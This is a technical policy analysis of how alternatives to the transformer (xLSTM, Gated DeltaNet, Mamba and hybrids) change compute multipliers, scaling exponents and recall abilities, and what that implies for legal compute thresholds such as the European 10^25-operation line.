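The largest controlled comparison comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues took the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. They trained this hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, keeping the training recipe largely the same. By the 6ND formula, training on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, which is above the European Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models and about one fortieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

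The hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on web text with 35% fewer tokens. Because the two models have almost the same number of parameters, this is a compute multiplier of about 1.5. They also trained at about the same speed, so the developer would save a similar share of chip time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the hybrid matched Olmo 3 with 49% fewer tokens, which would be a multiplier of almost 2. The multiplier evidently depends on whether one compares loss or test scores.

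The layers replaced in the hybrid used sliding windows, so Olmo 3 already avoided most of the quadratic attention compute. The multiplier of 1.5 must therefore come mainly from the hybrid learning more per token, as also seems to happen in xLSTM at short context lengths. This matters for compute thresholds because better counting can correct for an omitted attention term, but even an exact count of operations doesn't measure how much an architecture learns from the same text.

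Merrill and colleagues offer a theory to explain this. They prove, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, that hybrids can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. If training text contains many separate small tasks, an architecture that can represent more of them should learn more from each token. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

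They also ran a smaller study in which all architectures trained under the same conditions. It covered seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, each measured at five amounts of training text, for a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a 3:1 hybrid. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.22 + B / D^0.22,

with the same exponents for every architecture. The clearest difference was in B, the coefficient that governs how much text a model needs. It was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The 12% reduction sounds modest, but because the exponent is small, the transformer needs almost 1.8 times as many tokens to bring this term down to the same value.

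The total saving is smaller at the sizes the researchers trained. In their separate fit with free exponents, a transformer with 1 billion parameters needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size to reach the lowest loss in the study. At 7 billion parameters the estimate is 1.7 times, somewhat above the saving in the full run. The pure Gated DeltaNet had lower loss than the transformer when compared across all sizes at equal compute, but at 1 billion parameters it would need about 20% more tokens than the transformer to reach the same target loss.

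### A test with matched parameters

*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with pure linear-time models and 3:1 hybrids on a grid of six sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and five amounts of text, from 6 to 50 billion tokens. Sequences were 4,096 tokens long. The researchers adjusted the width of the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, so that models at each size had almost the same number of parameters. They took batch sizes and learning rates from an existing study and did not retune them for each architecture.

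For 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, their fitted formulas give a loss of about 2.15 for the standard transformer, 2.09 for a model built entirely from Kimi Delta Attention and 2.08 for the hybrid. The standard transformer's measured loss was 2.163, so these values are accurate to only about 0.01. At the rate used above, the differences from the standard transformer correspond to multipliers of about 1.7 for the pure Kimi Delta Attention model and 1.9 for the hybrid. The gap between those two models is too small to mean much.

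The study also includes a transformer with one improvement that adds little computation: it normalises the lists of numbers that self-attention compares. Its fitted loss is about 2.13, and using it as the baseline reduces the two multipliers to roughly 1.4 and 1.6. This one change therefore accounts for a large part of the new architectures' apparent advantage. The same may be true of other comparisons, since researchers who propose a new design rarely have much reason to look for the best possible transformer.

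Siems and colleagues also observed that, for small models, the lead of the linear-time models and hybrids shrank as text per parameter increased. They left the explanation to future work. Beck and colleagues found xLSTM ahead even with heavy over-training, so the evidence is mixed. Developers commonly over-train their models, and a multiplier measured at the compute-optimal point may overstate the difference between the models they release.

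### Operations on weights and operations on memory

Gelada and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about linear attention. They trained several architectures in two versions, one with ordinary self-attention and one with linear attention, on documents of about 64,000 tokens. The two versions performed equally well per training step at a context length of 32 tokens, but self-attention was clearly better at 8,192 tokens. It was also better for any given budget of operations, even though it uses more operations per step.

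They attribute this to the size of the memory. At 32 tokens, the two versions have equally large memories. But a transformer's memory grows with every token, while linear attention uses a table of fixed size, so at 8,192 tokens the transformer's memory is 256 times as large. A larger memory takes more operations to use, but it can store more of the text.

From this they derive a rule for allocating compute. A model's operations go either to its weights or to its memory, and increasing either improves the loss. If a model performs 100 operations on weights for each one on memory, doubling the memory would add only about 1% to the total, so the model should have more memory. The same reasoning applies when memory uses most of the operations, so a well-designed model should use roughly similar amounts on both. To test this, the researchers trained three transformers with about the same total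 compute but different balances between weights and memory, and the most balanced one did best.

By this standard, linear attention does far too few operations on memory, one for every 30 on weights, and a transformer with a very long context does far too many. A sliding window can restore the balance, but Gelada and colleagues found that it uses memory poorly. With memories of equal size, linear attention had a lower loss than a sliding window at every context length and compute budget they tested.

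Their proposal, power attention, enlarges the memory of a linear-time model without adding parameters. It raises each relevance score to a chosen power, which is equivalent to linear attention with a larger table. Squaring the scores makes the table about 32 times as large in a typical attention head, which would bring the ratio of 30 to 1 close to 1 to 1. When trained on sequences of 65,536 tokens, power attention reached a lower loss than self-attention or ordinary linear attention for the same number of operations. The researchers measured only its loss on general text, and they note that the best context length grew slowly with compute, which limits the benefit of such long sequences.

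These results are hard to reconcile with those of Beck and colleagues, because xLSTM has a small memory too. One of their xLSTMs, with 1.4 billion parameters, has four heads per layer, each with a memory table of 256 by 512 numbers. Updating and reading the tables takes about 3 million operations per token in each layer, by the formula 6ab, compared with about 100 million for the weights. The ratio is again about 30 to 1, yet xLSTM beat the transformer at 8,192 tokens, so memory size cannot be the whole explanation.

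The training text may be part of the reason. Gelada and colleagues used only very long documents, in which information from thousands of tokens earlier is more likely to help predict the next word. Beck and colleagues packed ordinary web documents together into each sequence, and a model gains little from remembering an unrelated document. If so, the multiplier between two architectures also depends on the text, and it could be different for models trained on books or code repositories than for models trained on web pages.

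A compute threshold applies to the total of operations on weights and on memory, so two models with the same total can differ in loss just because their developers divided the operations differently.

### The multipliers side by side

Each figure in the table is the transformer's compute divided by the alternative's, so a figure above one means the alternative needs less compute. The figures for xLSTM and Kimi Delta Attention are rough conversions from published fits or losses, while those for Gated DeltaNet come from the number of tokens needed. Since the studies use different baselines, text and counting rules, small differences between rows are not meaningful.

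Formula-based and hardware-based estimates of the same training run differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and most of the hybrid multipliers are no more than about twice that. But an architectural advantage benefits every model that uses the design, while counting errors can go in either direction. Except for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo run, every figure in the table comes from training budgets of at most about 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

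| Design compared with a transformer | Source | Largest budget behind the figure, in operations | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, sequences of 2,048 tokens | Beck and colleagues | up to 6 × 10^20 | about 1.8 |
| xLSTM, 8,192 tokens | Beck and colleagues | 6 × 10^20 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| xLSTM, 16,384 tokens | Beck and colleagues | up to 6 × 10^20 | about 2.6 |
| Kimi Delta Attention only | Siems and colleagues | 5 × 10^20 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
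| Gated DeltaNet only, 1 billion parameters | Merrill and colleagues | 10^21 | about 0.8 |
| Hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention | Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 1.2 |
| Hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention | Siems and colleagues | 5 × 10^20 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 1 billion parameters | Merrill and colleagues | 10^21 | about 1.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 7 billion parameters | Merrill and colleagues | 2.5 × 10^23 | about 1.5 |

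## Whether the gap between architectures stays fixed as models grow

A regulator needs to know the multiplier at 10^25 operations, far beyond the budgets of most of these experiments. A single correction can fix the threshold only if the multiplier is the same at every budget, in which case small experiments are enough to find it. Whether it is the same depends on the exponents in each architecture's scaling law. The published exponents for linear-time models are too close to the transformer's to tell, but those for the LSTM, an older design, seem to differ a lot.

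### The arithmetic of two scaling laws

Suppose that the loss of each architecture follows a power law,

L = λ × C^(−η),

where λ sets the height of the curve and η sets how steeply it falls. Call the reference design A and the new design B. They reach equal loss when λ_A × C_A^(−η_A) = λ_B × C_B^(−η_B). Solving for the compute that B needs gives

C_B = (λ_B / λ_A)^(1/η_B) × C_A^(η_A/η_B),

so the compute multiplier is

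C_A / C_B = (λ_A / λ_B)^(1/η_B) × C_A^(1 − η_A/η_B).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 at every budget, so the multiplier is constant. If B has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. If B has the smaller one, the multiplier shrinks, and at some budget the new design loses its advantage.

At η = 0.05, a 1% lower loss is equivalent to about 22% more compute (0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22), in line with the rough conversions above. Errors in the exponent also matter, because their effect grows with the range of compute. If B's exponent were 0.051 instead of 0.050, the multiplier would rise by about 5% for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 20% between 10^21 and 10^25 operations.

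Many researchers subtract the floor E from the loss before fitting the curve. The same formulas then hold with L − E in place of L, if both architectures have the same floor. This is reasonable to assume because the floor is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text itself is.

### The xLSTM exponents

Beck and colleagues fitted the simple power law, without a floor, to models trained at several fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. The last column below, calculated by applying the formula to their exponents, shows how much xLSTM's advantage would shrink between the study's largest run, at 8.5 × 10^22 operations, and the European threshold, which is about 120 times higher.

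| Tokens per parameter | Transformer exponent | xLSTM exponent | Advantage shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 1.4 |
| 44 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.2 |
| 110 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 1.1 |
| 220 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 1.1 |
| 550 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 1.2 |

Beck and colleagues did not extrapolate this way. They describe xLSTM as outscaling transformers. xLSTM did have lower loss at every budget they tested, but its scaling exponents were no better.

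The transformer has the larger exponent in every row, which is some evidence of a real difference. But the study gives no error bars for these figures, and rounding to three decimals alone allows any value from 1.2 to 1.5 in the top row. The transformer's own exponent also varies between 0.047 and 0.050 with no clear trend, a range as wide as the largest gap between the two architectures' exponents. Training a model with 7 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, takes less than 10^22 operations at 22 tokens per parameter, so the exponents in the top row come from runs that used much less compute than the study's largest.

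The missing floor may explain much of the difference. The better architecture is closer to the floor at any given budget, so its total loss falls more slowly in percentage terms even if the multiplier never changes. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and, at some budget, the transformer's loss is 2.5 and xLSTM's is 2.425. If the transformer's curve has a slope of 0.050 there, a constant multiplier of about 1.9 would give xLSTM a slope of 0.048. The difference between those slopes is nearly the gap in the top row. The losses are invented, but the example shows that the published exponents are compatible with a constant multiplier.

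The choice of exponents makes a large difference when extrapolating further. The equal-compute experiments gave a multiplier of about 1.9 at the top of their range, near 6 × 10^20 operations. At 10^25, the multiplier would fall to about 1.0 with the exponents for 22 tokens per parameter, leaving xLSTM no advantage, but only to about 1.5 with those for 110 tokens per parameter. The fit by Merrill and colleagues shows the opposite trend for hybrids, whose saving in tokens grows with model size.

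### The LSTM and the transformer

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was a leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. It processes text one token at a time and, like its descendant xLSTM, has a memory of fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with the same context length. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens. This suggests that LSTMs had trouble using distant text. The comparison matched models by parameter count rather than by operations, so it doesn't yield a compute multiplier.

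Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the compute gap between transformers and LSTMs. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and single-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on 128-token sequences of web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture. After they subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, the remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

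The gap between the LSTM and the transformer is much wider than the one for xLSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By the formula above, this multiplier grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2017 compute budgets and got a multiplier of about 77. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, the multiplier was 352, even for an early type of transformer that balanced parameters and training text poorly.

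They then estimated how much of the field's progress depends on scale. Their reconstruction gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM at 2023 compute budgets. On a logarithmic scale, where successive factors add up, the switch to the transformer contributes 72% of this gain. Including a better balance between parameters and training text, whose benefit also changes with compute, brings the scale-dependent share to 88%. But at about 10^15 operations, all the innovations they tested together gave only the 7.9-fold gain.

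The direction of this result is more certain than its size. By the 6ND formula, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, a fifty-millionth of the European threshold, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The 2017 figure was 91 instead of 77 in the version of the paper that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discussed in August 2026.

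Gundlach and colleagues also report finding very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better training settings might narrow the gap. Passing error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time may have hindered their LSTMs. But their sequences were only 128 tokens long, so the comparison left out the long contexts where Kaplan and colleagues had found LSTMs weakest.

Most of the published objections concern the share of progress that depends on scale, though they don't all imply the same correction. Forethought argues that MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* understates this share by crediting mixture-of-experts models with a fixed twofold gain. It cites two studies in which the gain over dense models keeps growing with compute. One estimates the gain at 7 times at 10^22 operations and the other at 20 times at 10^20, so its size is unsettled. A commenter on the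 paper adds that the full advantage appears only when each design is trained on the number of tokens that suits it best for the same compute. If these critics are right, the choice between dense and mixture-of-experts models already distorts compute thresholds more than the choice between transformers and linear-time models.

The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations, while the field has produced more than forty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement. Both are fair criticisms of the 88% figure, but neither gives a reason to doubt that the LSTM and the transformer have different scaling exponents.

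### Exponents within the transformer family

Researchers have usually thought that changes in architecture shift the scaling curve without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues found something close to this when they compared a modern transformer with one in the style of 2017. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern design and 0.089 for the older one, a difference they treat as minimal. Taken literally, though, even this gap would increase the modern design's advantage by a factor of about 2.2 between 10^17 and 10^25 operations.

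Exponents reveal much about architecture only when they come from a single study that tunes each design properly, because they also depend on the text, how it is split into tokens and how the floor is treated. For transformers alone, Kaplan and colleagues found 0.050 without subtracting a floor, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports 0.212 for a transformer with only two layers.

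Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, made such a comparison and concluded that architecture can change the exponent. They tested two modifications. The "boundary operator" rescales the model's running state at two points between its layers and adds back the output of the early layers:

new state = Norm(h) + α × e,

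where h is the running state, e is the early output and α is a constant. It adds almost no computation. "Model growth" duplicates the middle layers partway through training, and the copies then train separately. The idea is that a model can't make much use of its full depth early on, so the developer saves operations by adding layers later.

Between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, the multiplier over a standard transformer rose from 1.12 to 1.25 with the boundary operator alone and from 1.30 to 1.55 with both modifications. When the standard transformer was only made deeper, the multiplier stayed at 1.08. Chen and colleagues then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with both modifications, using about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, and its loss was slightly lower than they had predicted. On the data set used for that run, the fitted multiplier was 1.6 at 10^20 operations and 1.8 at the run's budget.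 They project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, about 8,000 times the budget of their largest run.

The improvement in the exponent depended on tuning. Training the model with the boundary operator using the standard transformer's settings raised its loss by only 0.0078 at a depth of eight layers, but the improvement in the exponent vanished. Most comparisons of linear-time models use at least part of the same training recipe for each architecture, so a small difference in exponents, or no difference, may reflect the recipe rather than the architectures.

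Both modifications leave self-attention as it is, so a legal correction that applied only to linear-time models would miss them.

### What this means for a number fixed in law

A compute threshold is easy to adjust if the gap between architectures is a constant multiplier. If a design needed half the compute of a standard transformer at every budget, a threshold of 5 × 10^24 for that design would match 10^25 for the transformer. The same factor would turn the American threshold of 10^26 into 5 × 10^25, and it would still apply if lawmakers changed either threshold. A regulator could measure the factor with affordable experiments and publish it.

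If the multiplier grows with compute, each threshold needs its own correction. The fits by Chen and colleagues imply multipliers of roughly 2.2 at 10^23 operations, where the European Commission sets its threshold for general-purpose models, 2.7 at 10^25 and 3.0 at 10^26. That spread is tolerable, since the Commission already accepts a 30% error in reported compute. If the gap grew like the one between the LSTM and the transformer, the correction would change almost sevenfold over the same range.

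Small experiments would also mislead the regulator. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look modest at first, or even reduce performance in small models. A regulator who had compared the two designs at a loss of 5.3 would have adopted a correction of about 8, more than forty times too small at 2023 budgets. A shrinking multiplier would cause the opposite error. If xLSTM's advantage faded by 10^25 operations, halving the threshold for xLSTM models would impose the duties on models less capable than the law intended.

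A correction also needs a fixed reference design, which current laws don't specify. Gundlach and colleagues show why this matters with mixture-of-experts transformers trained on more and more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against dense transformers, where the gain is a fixed factor of two.

Scale-dependent progress favours a fixed threshold, at least where the law limits the size of training runs instead of attaching duties to them. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 operations. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year, steadily weakening the cap, so they also propose restricting research on algorithms. But if most past gains appeared only because compute budgets kept growing, developers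 held below the cap would improve more slowly than the drafters expect. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that restricting research would be less necessary.

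## Why equal loss need not mean equal capability

Even a compute multiplier that held at every budget would only show which models reach the same loss. Because loss is an average over tokens, two architectures can have the same loss but predict different tokens well. Linear-time models are weakest when the next token depends on an exact detail from much earlier in the text. Few tokens in ordinary text are like this, so the weakness barely affects the loss, but it can make a model fail a task.

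### A memory that grows and one that doesn't

For each token, every self-attention layer in a transformer stores a value, which holds the content, and a key, which later tokens can use to find that value. The layer keeps each key-value pair separate, whereas linear attention adds all the pairs into a fixed-size table.

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) tests recall with lists such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", after which the model must give the number that followed each letter. If the key for A is (1, 0), the key for B is (0, 1), and each value is a single number, the table has two entries. After the first two pairs it holds (4, 3), and multiplying it by either key returns the right number because the keys don't overlap.

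In two dimensions, a third key has to overlap with at least one of the others. If the key for C is (0.6, 0.8), adding the value 6 under that key changes the table to (7.6, 7.8). The answers for A, B and C are now 7.6, 7.8 and 10.8, all wrong. Gated DeltaNet reduces the damage by first erasing what the table holds under C's key. With full erasure and no fading, the table becomes (4.72, 3.96), which gives 6 for C, but 4.72 for A and 3.96 for B. The answers for A and B are still wrong when rounded to whole numbers. Self-attention with the same three keys can get all three answers right to within 0.1, because it stores each pair separately and can weight close matches very heavily.

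A larger memory can hold a longer list, but a long enough list will still exceed it. If a list pairs n letters or names with one digit each, there are 10^n possible lists. A model that must answer any later question about the list needs a different memory state for each possible list, and a memory of b bits has only 2^b states. The model therefore needs at least 3.32 bits per pair, so a memory of 1,000 bits can hold at most 301 pairs, however well the model updates it.

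### Copying and recall

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of counting to prove a limit on copying. Given random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens, a model with fewer than L × log₂ D − 1 bits of memory will miscopy more than half of them.

They also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies such strings almost perfectly. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and outputs the token that followed. Its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, but its memory grows in proportion to the length. The method fails if the same short sequence occurs twice and is followed by different tokens each time.

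The theorem assumes random text, which a model can't compress. Natural language is easier to compress, and a fixed memory can be large. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The proof also doesn't show whether either architecture learns to copy when trained.

They therefore trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. A random string of 300 letters contains only about 1,400 bits, or 44 numbers of 32 bits each, so Mamba's memory can hardly have been too small, but Mamba was slower to learn how to use it. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the best transformer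 remained almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

Arora and colleagues proved a related bound for their recall test. To solve the test exactly, any model that reads the text from start to end needs a memory that grows in proportion to the length of the text. The bound also holds for transformers, whose memory does grow. It assumes that the numbers in the memory are bounded, and it doesn't give the length at which a given model will fail.

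The experiments trained six designs on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs, then tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each design, a larger memory almost always improved recall. But memory size alone doesn't predict recall, because designs with equal memory differed in how well they recalled, and Mamba used a small memory better than the other existing designs did.

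### What the average hides

Jelassi and colleagues also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokens. At a given size, Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity, and therefore lower loss. The researchers then asked both to find one person's number in a made-up phone book. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, was more accurate than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

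The result was similar but milder on ordinary documents. On SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, the 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short passages, but Mamba's score dropped faster as passages grew longer.

Arora and colleagues trained models on the same 10 billion tokens, and their results show even more clearly that models with similar loss can differ in recall. FDA and SWDE test whether a model can extract information from documents, while the common-sense tests have short prompts that require little recall. Higher scores are better on every measure except perplexity.

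| Model | Perplexity | FDA | SWDE | SQuAD | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.33 billion parameters | 7.26 | 73.2 | 42.0 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Mamba, 1.32 billion | 7.48 | 12.9 | 25.9 | 28.2 | 46.8 |
| Transformer, 360 million | 8.39 | 58.0 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 44.1 |

The two larger models differ in loss by only 0.03, or about 1.5%, yet the transformer scores almost six times as high on FDA. By the 6ND formula, the small transformer took less than a third as many operations to train as the larger Mamba. Its loss is also much higher, but it extracts information far better. The larger Mamba does better on the common-sense tests, so neither compute nor loss ranks these two models correctly on both kinds of task.

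Arora and colleagues also measured perplexity separately for tokens that depend on recall and for all others. The Transformer's perplexity was 1.74 on the recall tokens and 8.10 on the rest, compared with 1.96 and 8.29 for Mamba. These figures and the overall perplexities imply that recall tokens were about 7% of the text. Mamba's loss on them was 0.119 higher, but because they are so few, a reduction of about 0.009 in its loss on every other token would offset this. Two models can therefore have the same overall loss and still differ considerably in recall.

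Loss also averages over positions in the text. Gelada and colleagues plotted loss at each position for two small models with a context length of 1,024 tokens. With a sliding window of 32 tokens, predictions stopped improving after about the first 100 tokens, whereas with linear attention and the same amount of memory, they kept improving to the end.

### Keeping track of changes

Recall requires a model to find something stated outright in the text, while state tracking requires it to work out the result of a series of changes. For example, a model might be given a description of five balls in a row and a long list of swaps ("swap balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5"), and have to work out where ball 5 ended up. Following variables through a computer program can also require state tracking, as can following a chess game from moves written as pairs of squares.

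*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that Mamba and similar models have much the same limitation as transformers, even though a recurrent memory that updates at every step seems ideal for tracking changes. Both kinds of model can perform only computations in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can carry out. Tracking arbitrary swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer or Mamba model of fixed depth can track such swaps for texts of every length.

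A simple recurrent network can do this task with one layer because it applies a nonlinear function to its memory at each step. The LSTM belongs to this older family, although its loss was much worse than the transformer's. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal confirmed the difference by training small models. The simple recurrent network learned the task with one layer, but transformers and the two state-space designs they tried, including Mamba's, did not learn it with a fixed number of layers.

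The limit applies when a transformer's depth is fixed and the text can be any length. According to theoretical work summarised in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), a transformer can solve many such problems if its depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would then only double the required depth. Larger models also do better in practice. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and older models such as GPT-3.5 lost much of their accuracy at a depth of two updates, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-4o handled more, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. These models are now well behind the frontier, so the results are weak evidence of how many updates current models can handle.

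Some newer linear-time models also fall outside the proof, which covers models whose memory update is the same for every token or rescales each entry separately. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that a state-space model can track swaps if its update can use a freely chosen matrix for each token. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid have an update of this kind, which multiplies the memory by I − 2β × k × kᵀ. If β is 1 and k is (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) divided by √2, this matrix exchanges the first and third entries and leaves the others alone. The layer can therefore perform a swap with a single token, which Mamba can't do even though it is also a linear-time model.

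### When quadratic time is unavoidable

In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) proved a limit on any faster replacement for self-attention, including future ones. They considered the task of finding the most or least similar pair of documents in a collection. A thousand documents make 499,500 pairs, and doubling the collection roughly quadruples that number.

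The proof represents each document as a list of the keywords it contains. It assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about checking whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Roughly, the conjecture is that no method is substantially faster in general than trying every combination. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can find the best pair of documents in time that grows appreciably more slowly than the square of the number of documents. The same limit applies to finding some approximate answers.

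Alman and Yu also showed that one unit of standard attention, with small networks before and after it, can detect whether any pair in its input is more similar than a chosen threshold. A transformer therefore has enough computation to do this task on inputs of any size, while a linear-time model that makes a single pass must get some cases wrong once the inputs are large enough.

The proof doesn't give a length at which the difference appears, and it concerns the hardest collections, not typical ones. It also limits only total time, so it doesn't rule out a linear-time model that works through the comparisons in a long written chain of reasoning. Hybrids with even one layer of full self-attention still take quadratic time, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

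### Where a fixed memory does better

Recurrent models also have advantages, and which architecture looks stronger can depend on the order of the input. Jelassi and colleagues tested this with two versions of a lookup task. When the text came before the question, the model had to store all of it, and transformers did better on long inputs. When the question came first, the model could ignore everything irrelevant. Recurrent models worked perfectly in this version on texts longer than any in their training, and outperformed two of the three types of transformer tested. Jelassi and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which LSTMs easily learned to track a small changing state over long sequences, while transformers failed on sequences unlike those in training.

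In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) divided in-context learning into three parts. In their basic task, a model receives a stream of noisy measurements, uses them to estimate a hidden quantity and predicts each next measurement. They scored models by regret, the total error beyond that of the best possible predictor.

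One part is combining the evidence into an estimate. The researchers compared the simplest one-layer versions of both designs, linear attention and a state-space model with a fixed update rule. Regret grew with the square root of the number of steps in both, but it was at least 15% higher for linear attention. Practical models also differed in what they learned most readily. A one-layer Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret when all past evidence was equally relevant, while the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's when recent evidence mattered more. Different starting weights largely closed both gaps, so the gaps reflected the solutions training tends to reach, not what either design can represent.

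Some tasks require a model to match each outcome to something that happened a fixed number of steps earlier. In a test with 30 options and feedback delayed by 16 steps, the smallest transformer that performed well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 model that did.

Attention had a large advantage in the remaining part, finding an earlier item by its content. To look up one of R stored items, the transformer needed a width that grows only with the logarithm of R, while the state-space models covered by the proof needed a width roughly proportional to R. When Arda and colleagues raised the number of items from 8 to 128, the smallest width at which a transformer did well stayed between 10 and 24, but it rose steeply for Mamba-2. At fixed depth, linear attention without the sharp weighting of softmax failed at any width. These experiments used small models and synthetic data,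 so they don't show how much the differences matter in a large language model.

A fixed memory also makes a model more efficient to run. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) compared a Mamba and a Llama-style transformer, each with about 50 million parameters, on four artificial therapy sessions. At 4,096 tokens, Mamba used 12.5 times less memory and ran 10.7 times faster. At 8,192 tokens, the transformer ran out of memory.

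Both models had random weights, so the benchmark measures resource use and can't show how well either design would interpret a session. The memory figures also depend on the software. Koledoye and colleagues found that the transformer's memory use grew with the square of the sequence length, but Jelassi and colleagues note that efficient implementations of the same attention mechanism need memory that grows only in proportion to length.

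### How few attention layers restore recall

A hybrid of linear-time and self-attention layers might recover most of a transformer's recall with a fraction of the compute, since even one layer of full self-attention keeps an entry for every token. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* tested this with 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. The models used six kinds of linear-time layer, either alone or with one self-attention layer for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear-time layers.

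Among the larger models, the ratio of linear-time to self-attention layers hardly affected the average score on six ordinary language tests, which stayed mostly between 0.55 and 0.57, but it affected recall a lot. On RULER, a set of tests that includes retrieving facts from a text and tracing links between them, pure linear-time models scored from about 0.1 to 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for the transformer. Most hybrids came close to the transformer or overtook it once a quarter of their layers used self-attention. The researchers note that developers often choose the ratio by minimising loss, which could lead them to use too few self-attention layers with no sign of the problem in the training figures.

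The kind of linear layer mattered too. Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet or HGRN-2, which control what the memory forgets, beat the transformer by 2 to 5 percentage points at their best ratio. Hybrids with RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, scored near zero even with self-attention added. But MiniMax built a much larger hybrid with lightning attention, which has essentially the same update as RetNet, and *Every Attention Matters* cites earlier work in which hybrids surpassed pure self-attention at retrieval. The failures at 1.3 billion parameters may therefore not carry over to larger models, and the study that found them leaves open whether its ratios hold above 10 billion parameters or at 128,000 tokens.

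Another result suggests that far fewer self-attention layers can be enough. Koledoye and colleagues summarise a comparison by Waleffe and colleagues of models with 8 billion parameters. Pure Mamba models matched or beat transformers at ordinary language tasks but did much worse at recall. A hybrid with self-attention in only 7% to 8% of its layers closed the gap.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off self-attention in three trained hybrid models, two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and the recurrent layers did not compensate. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for almost perfect retrieval. They conclude that self-attention specialises mainly in retrieval. However, with 15% of the heads, the models kept only 84% of their performance on the MMLU exam, so the other heads were presumably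 useful too.

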